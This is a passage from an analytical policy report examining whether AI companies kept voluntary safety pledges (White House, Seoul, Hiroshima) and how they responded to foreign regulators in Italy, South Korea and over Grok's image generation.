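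| 5. Marking AI content | Watermark or label AI-made audio and images, and offer a tool that recognises them | Yes, by trying the product |
| 6. Public reports | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model | Yes, except for what the company leaves out |
| 7. Research on social risks | Give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy | Papers, yes; priority, no |
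| 8. Social benefits | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and public education about AI | Barely, because almost any project would count |

Under the pledge, companies had to report risks but not remove them, and they needed no outside approval to release a model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). Ee and O’Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or when they would let the public download one. Meta already allowed downloads of some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were more reluctant. The companies also did not promise to watermark text. A developer could find that its model gave useful help with a weapon, withhold the details as too dangerous to publish,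 and release the model anyway, arguably without breaking any of the eight commitments.

### What they stood to gain at home

According to a New York Times article, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, the companies wanted to forestall or shape legislation and to signal that they were handling the technology carefully. Experts told the Times that the companies' practices already reflected the commitments.

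The public record better supports the view that the companies wanted to shape regulation than that they wanted to forestall it. The administration called the pledge a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep it until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A company that helped to settle the wording could therefore expect to influence the rules that followed. Biden's executive order on AI came soon after, in October 2023, and built on the commitments, as the White House later confirmed. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said on the day of the ceremony that the commitments created a model for other governments. Microsoft went further and supported a licensing regime for the most powerful models. A company that wanted no law at all would be unlikely to ask for licences, although licences might also burden smaller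 rivals more than Microsoft.

None of this shows why the companies signed. The two purposes are a newspaper's interpretation, the executives were speaking to audiences they hoped to please, and nobody seems to have published an internal document that settles the question. The companies could also have signed for some other reason and welcomed any influence on later rules as a side effect.

In the decision sum set out earlier, though, the companies hardly needed a foreign motive. C, the cost of keeping the promise, was small if they were already doing most of what it required. D, the expected retaliation at home, was probably negative, because the administration wanted signatures and was about to write rules. The penalty for a breach was also small. WFDD's *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI*, an NPR report, found no exact outline of how the White House could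 hold a company to its word. With those values, the total is positive even if F, the loss abroad that the promise averts, is zero, so a signature in July 2023 provides almost no evidence about international reputation.

The timing also suggests domestic pressure, since the pledge followed the May meeting and what Bloomberg Government called months of behind-the-scenes lobbying. But the European Union was also close to adopting its AI Act, which, according to the New York Times article, had prompted many of the companies to encourage regulation in the United States. They may have hoped that an American model would compete with the European one.

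### The same companies at Bletchley Park

The administration wanted the pledge to spread to other countries. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists 20 other governments that the administration consulted, from Australia to the UK. The administration also presented the commitments as a complement to the G7's Hiroshima process and to the AI safety summit that the UK was planning for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park.

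Before the summit, the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the seven companies that had signed in July to publish their policies on nine areas of safety, according to MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). MIRI, a research institute that is usually critical of the industry, thought most of the requests were fine. Six companies published their policies on 27 October, about a month after the request. The UK Government's full list also includes a policy from Inflection, the seventh company.

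On the same day, the UK published a set of recommended practices. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes them as a point of reference, not mandatory policy. One was responsible capability scaling, in effect a frontier safety framework that also specifies how dangerous a model would have to be before the company slowed or paused its work. The White House commitments did not tie decisions to test results in this way.

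Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly compared the six policies with the UK's 42 practices. A team of 15 researchers gave 2 points for a practice a policy clearly met, 1 for a possible match and 0 for a failure. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Meta lost many points on securing weights and preventing misuse, which are hard to do when people can download the model. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but the researchers suspected its wording was too broad.

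Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. The UK government had no power to compel these companies, but it got them to describe publicly what they already did, which is some evidence that they cared about their standing abroad. It did not get the others to adopt scaling policies, the most demanding practice, in time for the summit. Most developers promised to do that only in the Seoul pledge of May 2024. Google DeepMind is based in London, so the UK was hardly a foreign audience for it.

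Two companies that had not signed the White House pledge, France's Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI, took part in a session on testing at the summit. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, lists them among the participants who recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. xAI therefore appeared in a safety statement abroad but never joined the pledge at home, the reverse of what we would expect if only domestic pressure mattered. But this recognition committed the companies to very little, and xAI had been public for less than four months.

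### How the signatories scored

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani made the most thorough check of the White House pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, and all four settled the rest by discussion. They used documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

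The mean score is 53.3% in the results of the final published text, 54% in its abstract and 52% on the journal's web page. The table groups the companies by when they signed and whether they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety.

| Signed | In the Forum? | Companies and scores (%) | Group mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Yes | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67 | 74 |
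| July 2023 | No | Inflection 37 | 37 |
| September 2023 | No | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | No | Apple 13 | 13 |

(The published text lists Adobe at 36.7%, but the averages it reports work only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Companies did worst on guarding model weights, with a mean of 17%. One passage in the results gives 22.9%, but the mean can't be higher than 20.8%, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

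The mean score for encouraging outsiders to find faults was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Those zeros are arguably more damning than the zeros for protecting model weights, because a company has good reason to keep its defences secret, while a bounty for finding faults works only if people know about it.

Some of the high scores are not very informative. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI content, but many met that commitment only because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every risk listed in the pledge. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because each had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute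 access to its models.

### Why the early signatories did better

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Forum members averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. These two comparisons are nearly the same because all six Forum members signed in July. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum five days after the July ceremony, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored below the September average, but it is a poor test case because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024.

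Neither comparison shows that signing improved anyone's conduct. All 16 companies signed, so the study has no non-signatories to compare them with, whereas King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, either. Companies may have earned some points for work that predates the pledge, because the automated part of the search covered anything they had done since the beginning of 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to clarify what they did differently because they signed.

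The White House also approached the companies in an order that favoured the July companies. It began with frontier developers, which were the most likely to have safety teams and built the kind of model the commitments were written for. Some later signatories largely didn't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them. The July companies had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices fitted the commitments better.

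Forum membership also earned points directly. The researchers awarded one indicator, about a forum that shares information about risks, largely on the basis of membership. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so this one accounts for at most about a tenth of the gap between members and non-members.

The early joiners of the Climate Challenge programme also did more than the late ones, and they had faced more political pressure at home. The AI scores fit that pattern but don't explain it. They also have no simple relationship with foreign sales. Apple makes more than half its sales outside the United States and came last, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic, whose foreign business was tiny by comparison, came second. Total sales are a crude measure of exposure, since few people abroad chose a phone based on its maker's AI safety record.

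### Scoring what companies publish

The scores depend on what companies publish, so they may not show whether a company kept its promises. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero out of three for guarding weights, while one that publishes an excellent security policy its staff ignore could score three. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and that only the commitment on public reports required them to publish anything.

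Microsoft's record shows how hard it is to judge a company's conduct from its documents. Shortly before the July ceremony, it was dealing with a hack that the Chinese government had organised against US officials' email. The attackers had apparently obtained one of Microsoft's most closely guarded keys. Microsoft later tied for the highest score on guarding weights because it described a secure research environment and controls on access, which doesn't prove that the weights are safe. The hack doesn't prove that description wrong, because it concerned email and came before the pledge.

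The scoring rules also did not count contradictory behaviour against companies. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Other companies that had signed alongside these two in July 2023 gave little more when asked directly. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. Amazon replied with a general account of its safety work, which included certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI (Schrantz, 2025). Google answered item by item, but its evidence for keeping the commitment to share information included its signature on the Seoul pledge, which was itself a newer promise.

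## 2024 to 2026: the Seoul pledge and who kept it

The Seoul pledge that Google cited to the Brennan Center is formally called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies made the pledge on 21 May 2024, at the opening of an AI summit that the British and South Korean governments co-hosted. Nine of them had already signed the White House pledge. The other seven were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China, and xAI from the United States.

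Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as the chip maker Nvidia, the start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) repeats the eight White House commitments almost item for item. It also adds a link between test results and what a company does next, which the White House commitments lacked.

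Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless reduced, and to publish a safety framework explaining all this by the Paris summit. It also promised to continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

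Suppose a company won't accept more than a 1% chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. (These figures are invented, and real frameworks mostly describe capabilities instead of probabilities.) Tests suggest that the chance would be 4% without safeguards. If safeguards stop 80% of dangerous uses, the chance falls to 0.8% and the company can release the model. If they stop only 70%, the chance is still 1.2%, so the company has to improve them or hold the model back.

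The company sets the 1% threshold, runs the tests and estimates how well its safeguards work, and a fairly small change in the safeguard estimate reverses the decision. It can also move the threshold. The pledge allows companies' approaches, including the promise to hold models back, to "evolve" with the science if they explain the changes publicly. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A company that explained its reasons publicly could argue that it had kept to the letter of the Seoul pledge, though under that reading the promise would constrain it very little.

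Like the White House text of July 2023, the Seoul pledge covers only models at the frontier, so a company behind the leaders could claim that it had nothing to test. It would find it harder to excuse not publishing a framework, because that duty had a deadline and anyone can check whether it was met. Most counts of who kept the pledge measure only who published a framework.

### Why make promises to Britain and South Korea

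Neither host government could require any of this from a company in California or Abu Dhabi, but they could offer publicity alongside respected peers. The UK government's press release for the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, called the 16 signatories the most significant AI technology companies around the world. It included statements from people at 13 of them and praise from well-known researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. This publicity was probably worth more to the Technology Innovation Institute than to Google, which was already widely recognized as important.

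The hosts also offered signatories a chance to influence later rules. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the pledge set a precedent for global standards, and South Korea's science minister expected it to become best practice across the industry. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, presented it as a step towards law, saying it helped to lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

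Some companies had little to lose by signing. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before, and its vice president of global affairs said the pledge would encourage broader use of practices like it. A company in that position sees its rivals promise to take on burdens it already carries, so it would have had reason to sign even if it didn't care what Britain or South Korea thought.

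The hosts also had not shown that they would punish a broken promise. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". The British government wanted a successful summit too, and complaining about the last set of promises would have made it harder to announce new ones.

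In the decision sum, then, signing in May 2024 had a small C, because any new work was months away, and a small qB. Even a modest gain in standing abroad would have justified it. xAI is the clearest example of a company that might have wanted such a gain, since it had not signed the pledge at home. The statements in the press release don't show why any company signed. In one of them, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the summit in France. Inflection had not published one by the end of 2025.

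### Twelve out of twenty

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. An early 2025 version of the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows 11 companies with published frameworks, including xAI, whose document was still a draft. Nvidia was not yet listed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) puts the March total at 12.

More than half of those twelve frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment of the science for governments. At least seven companies must therefore have published in the first three months of that year, around the deadline. At most five had published in the 15 months or so before that, starting with the first framework in September 2023. No more companies published a framework in 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang,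 Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing by November, and METR still listed the same twelve companies in December.

On the timing test, this is the best evidence so far that a foreign event affected what developers did. No American law yet required these documents, and the deadline came from a pledge to two foreign governments. It seems unlikely that all seven developers already had a framework and were waiting for the summit to publish it, and a company that only wanted a good moment to publish could have found one later in 2025. The eight that missed the deadline apparently felt very little pressure to catch up after the summit.

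| Home country | Published a framework by December 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

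Nine of the 11 American signatories published a safety framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. The American companies are mostly larger and closer to the frontier, so they had more staff to write a framework and more need for one. Companies did not always publish even when their home government hosted a summit. South Korea co-hosted the summit where Samsung signed, and France hosted the one where Mistral's framework was due, but neither company published one.

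The sample is also too small to show whether early joiners are more sincere, as they were in the Climate Challenge programme. Ten of the original 16 companies published frameworks, as did two of the four that joined later. If one more latecomer had published, that group would have had the higher rate.

Several of the companies that published nothing let the public download their models. A company can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so a promise about which models it will release restricts it more than it would a company that can withdraw its models. But Meta also released downloadable models and did publish a framework, so this is at most part of the explanation.

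The Seoul pledge required more than publishing a framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the original signatories shortly after the Paris summit and reported that most had not delivered everything they had promised (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, reprinted in the Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). These included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Stelling, Murray and colleagues later scored all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The scores were low, largely because the companies had made few specific commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* adds that many frameworks don't explicitly connect a model's capabilities to the real-world harm they could cause. Without that connection, it's hard to explain why a threshold is set where it is.

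Nobody seems to have published a full count of the 20 signatories in 2026, and a new one would mean something different because the law has changed. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Hendrycks was right that the pledge would lead towards domestic regulation, at least in one state. An American developer that publishes a framework now may simply be obeying the law, so the December 2025 list is the last that measures mainly voluntary compliance. Even then, some companies had signed the EU's code, which also calls for a framework.

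### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most recent partial count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Its index tries to put reputational pressure on developers by grading them publicly about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

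One indicator covers the Seoul pledge. Seven of the nine companies had signed, and five of those seven had published a framework.

| Company | Seoul pledge | Framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | C |
| Meta | Signed | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed | None | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | D− |
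| xAI | Signed | Published | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | F |
| Mistral | Signed | None | F |

Signing the pledge is a poor guide to the rest of a company's conduct. Mistral signed and ranked last, below the two companies that never signed. xAI signed and published, but the institute found no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, although making that connection was the pledge's main purpose.

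The indicator also has problems. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded Z.ai's framework as published, while METR listed the company among those that had published nothing. By July 2026 the institute agreed with METR. The ratings of how far companies have implemented their frameworks also depend heavily on what the companies report. In November 2025 the institute recorded xAI's claim that it had implemented most of its framework. In 2026 xAI did not return the survey, and its rating fell to "in progress".

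The same difficulty affects the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, and they are the top five. Careful companies are probably more willing to answer questions, and answering probably also gives the panel something to reward. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributes the gap between leaders and stragglers partly to limited disclosure.

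Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, considers the index a success. He said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that companies had shown little interest in taking part at first, but that more than half now did and the survey was affecting their internal discussions. But answering a survey is much easier for a company than changing how it develops models, and the four highest-ranked companies are the same four that weakened their promises to pause.

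A company can also dispute whether the institute is a fair judge. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral answered that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because the businesses that use those models add their own safety controls. This objection has some merit when applied to the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised by February 2025.

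### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the British parliamentarians

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a test of whether criticism from abroad can get a company to keep its promise. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. About three weeks later, it published a model card, a short document on the model's abilities, limits and tests. At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI had organised, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable.

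Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

It's hard to tell from the pledge's text who was right. It requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to report publicly on the model's capabilities and limits, but it sets no deadline for the report and doesn't define deployment. Google may have done all its testing on time, but the public used the model for three weeks with no way to know that. The parliamentarians had a good case that this defeated the purpose of promising transparency, but a weaker one that it broke a specific term.

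The letter can't have sped up the Gemini 2.5 documents, which were already out. Any effect should show in later releases. Google published safety documents for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, at about the time it released the model in November 2025. But by then its duties under the EU's AI Act had begun to apply, and California had passed SB 53. Either would have been a reason to prepare the documents sooner. Google was also facing criticism in the United States. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) had reported the Future of Life Institute's unfavorable assessment in July, six weeks before the letter.

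Google changed less in other respects. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited it with a broader framework, which now covered manipulation and the risks of using models inside the company. But the institute could not tell which body within Google could stop a release without executives' agreement, and it left Google's overall grade at C. The letter may have helped make Google's reports more punctual, but the evidence that it did more is weak.

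This is also a poor test of how much foreign criticism matters, because Google DeepMind is based in London. The parliamentarians wrote as individuals, and criticism from the British government, which had accepted the promise, would have been more worrying.

### Chinese developers

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. The summit closed the next day with a ministerial statement in which, according to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The Chinese government did not join the statement, so Zhipu's pledge went further than anything its own government agreed to in Seoul.

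Zhipu's signing of the Seoul pledge is the best evidence that a Chinese developer cared about its reputation abroad. But China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier and often praised it, so Zhipu wasn't really defying Beijing.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance organised the commitments under the guidance of the industry ministry. Singer finds that some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text and thinks the Seoul pledge directly inspired the Chinese commitments.

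| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | British and South Korean governments | Industry alliance guided by the industry ministry |
| Testing | Before release and, as appropriate, during training | Before release and throughout the model's life |
| Openness | Report on capabilities and limits | Much the same |
| Thresholds | The central duty, with a promise to hold back models that exceed them | Not a focus |
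| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Broader duties on data and infrastructure |
| Downloadable models | No separate duty | A specific line on safety measures for them |

The Chinese companies therefore adopted most of the Seoul pledge but left out its most demanding part. Singer suggests that the Chinese government saw fixed red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to appear to be starting another crackdown on technology companies. If so, the government influenced what the companies promised as well as which companies signed.

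The companies also had a practical reason to join. The alliance's recommendations and its self-discipline pledge of 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A developer that expects this to happen again would want to be a member.

Chinese developers have published little about severe risks since then. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers updated the Chinese commitments in July 2025, adding a promise to assess more thoroughly how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields", and that five more companies signed. That month, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a framework as a model for others. For dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it sets yellow lines that trigger extra precautions and red lines that can stop a release. This is close to what the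 Seoul signatories promised to write, but no developer has to adopt it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without disclosing the results.

None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul pledge had published a framework by the end of 2025, and Zhipu still hadn't by June 2026. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the first major Chinese developer to go public, with a market value of $7 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. The listing gave Zhipu more outside investors to impress, but they bought shares while the framework was overdue, either because they didn't know about the delay or because they didn't mind it.

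On balance, Beijing's wishes explain Chinese developers' commitments better than concern for their reputation abroad does. Seventeen companies signed a domestic pledge when a body close to the government asked them to, but only three ever signed the Seoul pledge. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have many users abroad, signed the domestic pledge but not the Seoul one. The Future of Life Institute describes Z.ai as leaving its strategy for the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which one of the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity". Chinese law already requires developers of public chatbots to register their models and pass a security assessment, which mostly concerns content and discrimination. A company with a limited safety staff will give priority to the regulator that can block its product over writing a document for Britain.

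International reputation probably explains some of the signatures. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul pledge days before the Paris summit, when foreign attention was at its highest, and they had no obvious domestic need to sign. But reputation apparently wasn't enough to make them write the safety framework the pledge required.

Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute also signed the pledge without publishing a framework, and neither is subject to the Chinese government, so the failure is not unique to China. A simpler explanation for all five might be that nobody they depended on was asking for a framework. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make frameworks compulsory. If regulators did so and the frameworks appeared within months, that would be strong evidence that domestic demand was what had been missing.

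### The Hiroshima reports

Companies commit to less under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process than under the Seoul pledge. The G7 countries launched the process in May 2023 and agreed on its code of conduct that December. The code lists 11 actions for developers, from identifying risks to labelling AI content. A questionnaire for companies opened at the Paris summit in February 2025. Companies that fill it in only have to describe what they do, and no answer commits them to holding back a model.

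Of the 24 organisations that had reported by late November 2025, Bogen and colleagues count nine from Japan, seven from the United States, and two each from Canada and Germany. Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. The G7 members Britain, France and Italy had none.

Japan's lead is some evidence against the idea that companies report to impress foreigners. Japan chaired the G7 when the process began and named it after a Japanese city, so a Japanese company that reports is supporting its own government's project. Some interviewees in the study by Ema and colleagues did want international recognition, and a company can have both motives. But if foreign reputation were the main motive, it would be odd for reporting to be most popular in the country that started it.

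Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google submitted reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not, although all three are from G7 countries. Chinese developers couldn't easily have taken part, because the framework is open only to organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or one of its AI initiatives, or that follow its AI recommendation.

The reports describe how companies organise themselves more than how dangerous their models are. Thirteen of the 24 cover company-wide practices, ten mix these with details of particular models, and one concentrates on models. Six organisations wrote mainly as users of AI and eight as developers, with the rest somewhere in between. Several marked questions about training or safeguards as not applicable, and about a third relied on links to other documents. A reader can learn who is responsible for risk at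 a company or how it handles incidents. The reader still needs the framework that the company promised in Seoul, and a report on its latest model, to find out whether the company tested that model before release and what it would have done if the results had been bad.

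## 2023 to early 2026: foreign regulators and access to their markets

Privacy and media regulators could threaten to shut AI companies out of their markets, and several acted against OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI between 2023 and early 2026. The governments behind the Seoul pledge and the Hiroshima questionnaire never made that threat against companies that ignored either one. Exporters in other industries adopted environmental standards that were common among their foreign customers, so we might expect the loss of a whole national market to influence an AI developer too.

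These cases are only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk. The ChatGPT and DeepSeek cases were mainly about privacy, and the case against xAI's chatbot Grok was about sexualised images. A company that rewrites its privacy policy to get back into a country might still refuse to hold back a dangerous model.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). In practice this meant closing ChatGPT in Italy. Ten days earlier the Garante had received a report of a breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment information (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so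 much personal data to train its models, and no way of keeping out children under 13.

OpenAI left Italy within about a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). On 12 April the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set the terms for a return. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to be more open about its use of data, respect the rights of users and non-users, and settle the legal basis for training on users' data.

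ChatGPT came back in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block. OpenAI had published a page, available worldwide, explaining which personal data it trained on. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) counts this page among OpenAI's improvements in transparency. OpenAI also let users worldwide keep their conversations out of training, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data, and added an age check for Italians. One national regulator therefore seems to have changed the product for everybody, although OpenAI may have planned the training setting anyway, since business customers wanted one too.

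OpenAI hasn't published how much the Italian market was worth to it. Direct sales there were probably small, because the company had been selling ChatGPT subscriptions for less than two months. The bigger danger was that other European regulators would follow Italy, and they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT that April. The expected loss abroad, F in the decision sum, should therefore include losses from other markets that might close next. OpenAI still faced legal risk after cooperating. The Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

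### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose free chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek made no commitments, replying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

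DeepSeek responded differently in South Korea, where the privacy commission sent its questions on 31 January. The company appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy for Korean users, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

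Italy and South Korea have similar populations, so market size doesn't explain the difference. The size of the legal commitment might. Accepting the Garante's authority would have meant accepting a privacy law that applies across the EU and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In South Korea, DeepSeek had to satisfy only one regulator, which offered it a way to return to the market. DeepSeek may also have learned from what happened in Italy.

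Neither market can have brought in much money, because the app was free. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so Italians could still use them through other companies' services. But it did give undertakings on privacy to Britain's Information Commissioner's Office in 2026, along with nine other developers, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*. The ten were largely promising to obey the law, which already covered the practices at issue.

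### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

X conceded little at first. India ordered a review of Grok on 2 January, and five days later the company insisted it was "in compliance" with Indian law, an official said in LexisNexis' *X tells IT Ministry it is ‘in compliance’ with Indian law* (2026). The government found the answer inadequate. By 11 January X had accepted its mistake, according to government sources in LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). Malaysia's regulator received two replies that relied on users to report bad images. It blocked Grok on 11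 January, a day after Indonesia did.

xAI had meanwhile restricted image tools to paying customers, but TechSpot (2026) found that this stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. On 14 January X announced a broader change. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, anywhere. X would block the generation of new images of that kind only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW reported. The next morning the Associated Press could still edit images with a free account, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

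The table counts days from the regulator's order, block or first formal inquiry, except for DeepSeek's return to South Korea, which it counts from the suspension.

| Authority and product | What it demanded | Company's response | Access restored | Where the change applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Openness about data, a legal basis for training, age checks | Withdrew after about 1 day | After about 4 weeks | Partly worldwide |
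| Italy, DeepSeek | An account of the data it collected | Denied within 2 days that the law applied | No agreement in the weeks that followed | Withdrawal from Italy only |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | Compliance with privacy law | Suspended downloads after 15 days | After 72 days | Mostly South Korea |
| India, Grok | A review of the chatbot and its safeguards | Accepted fault after 9 days | No block | Content removed; 14 January change |
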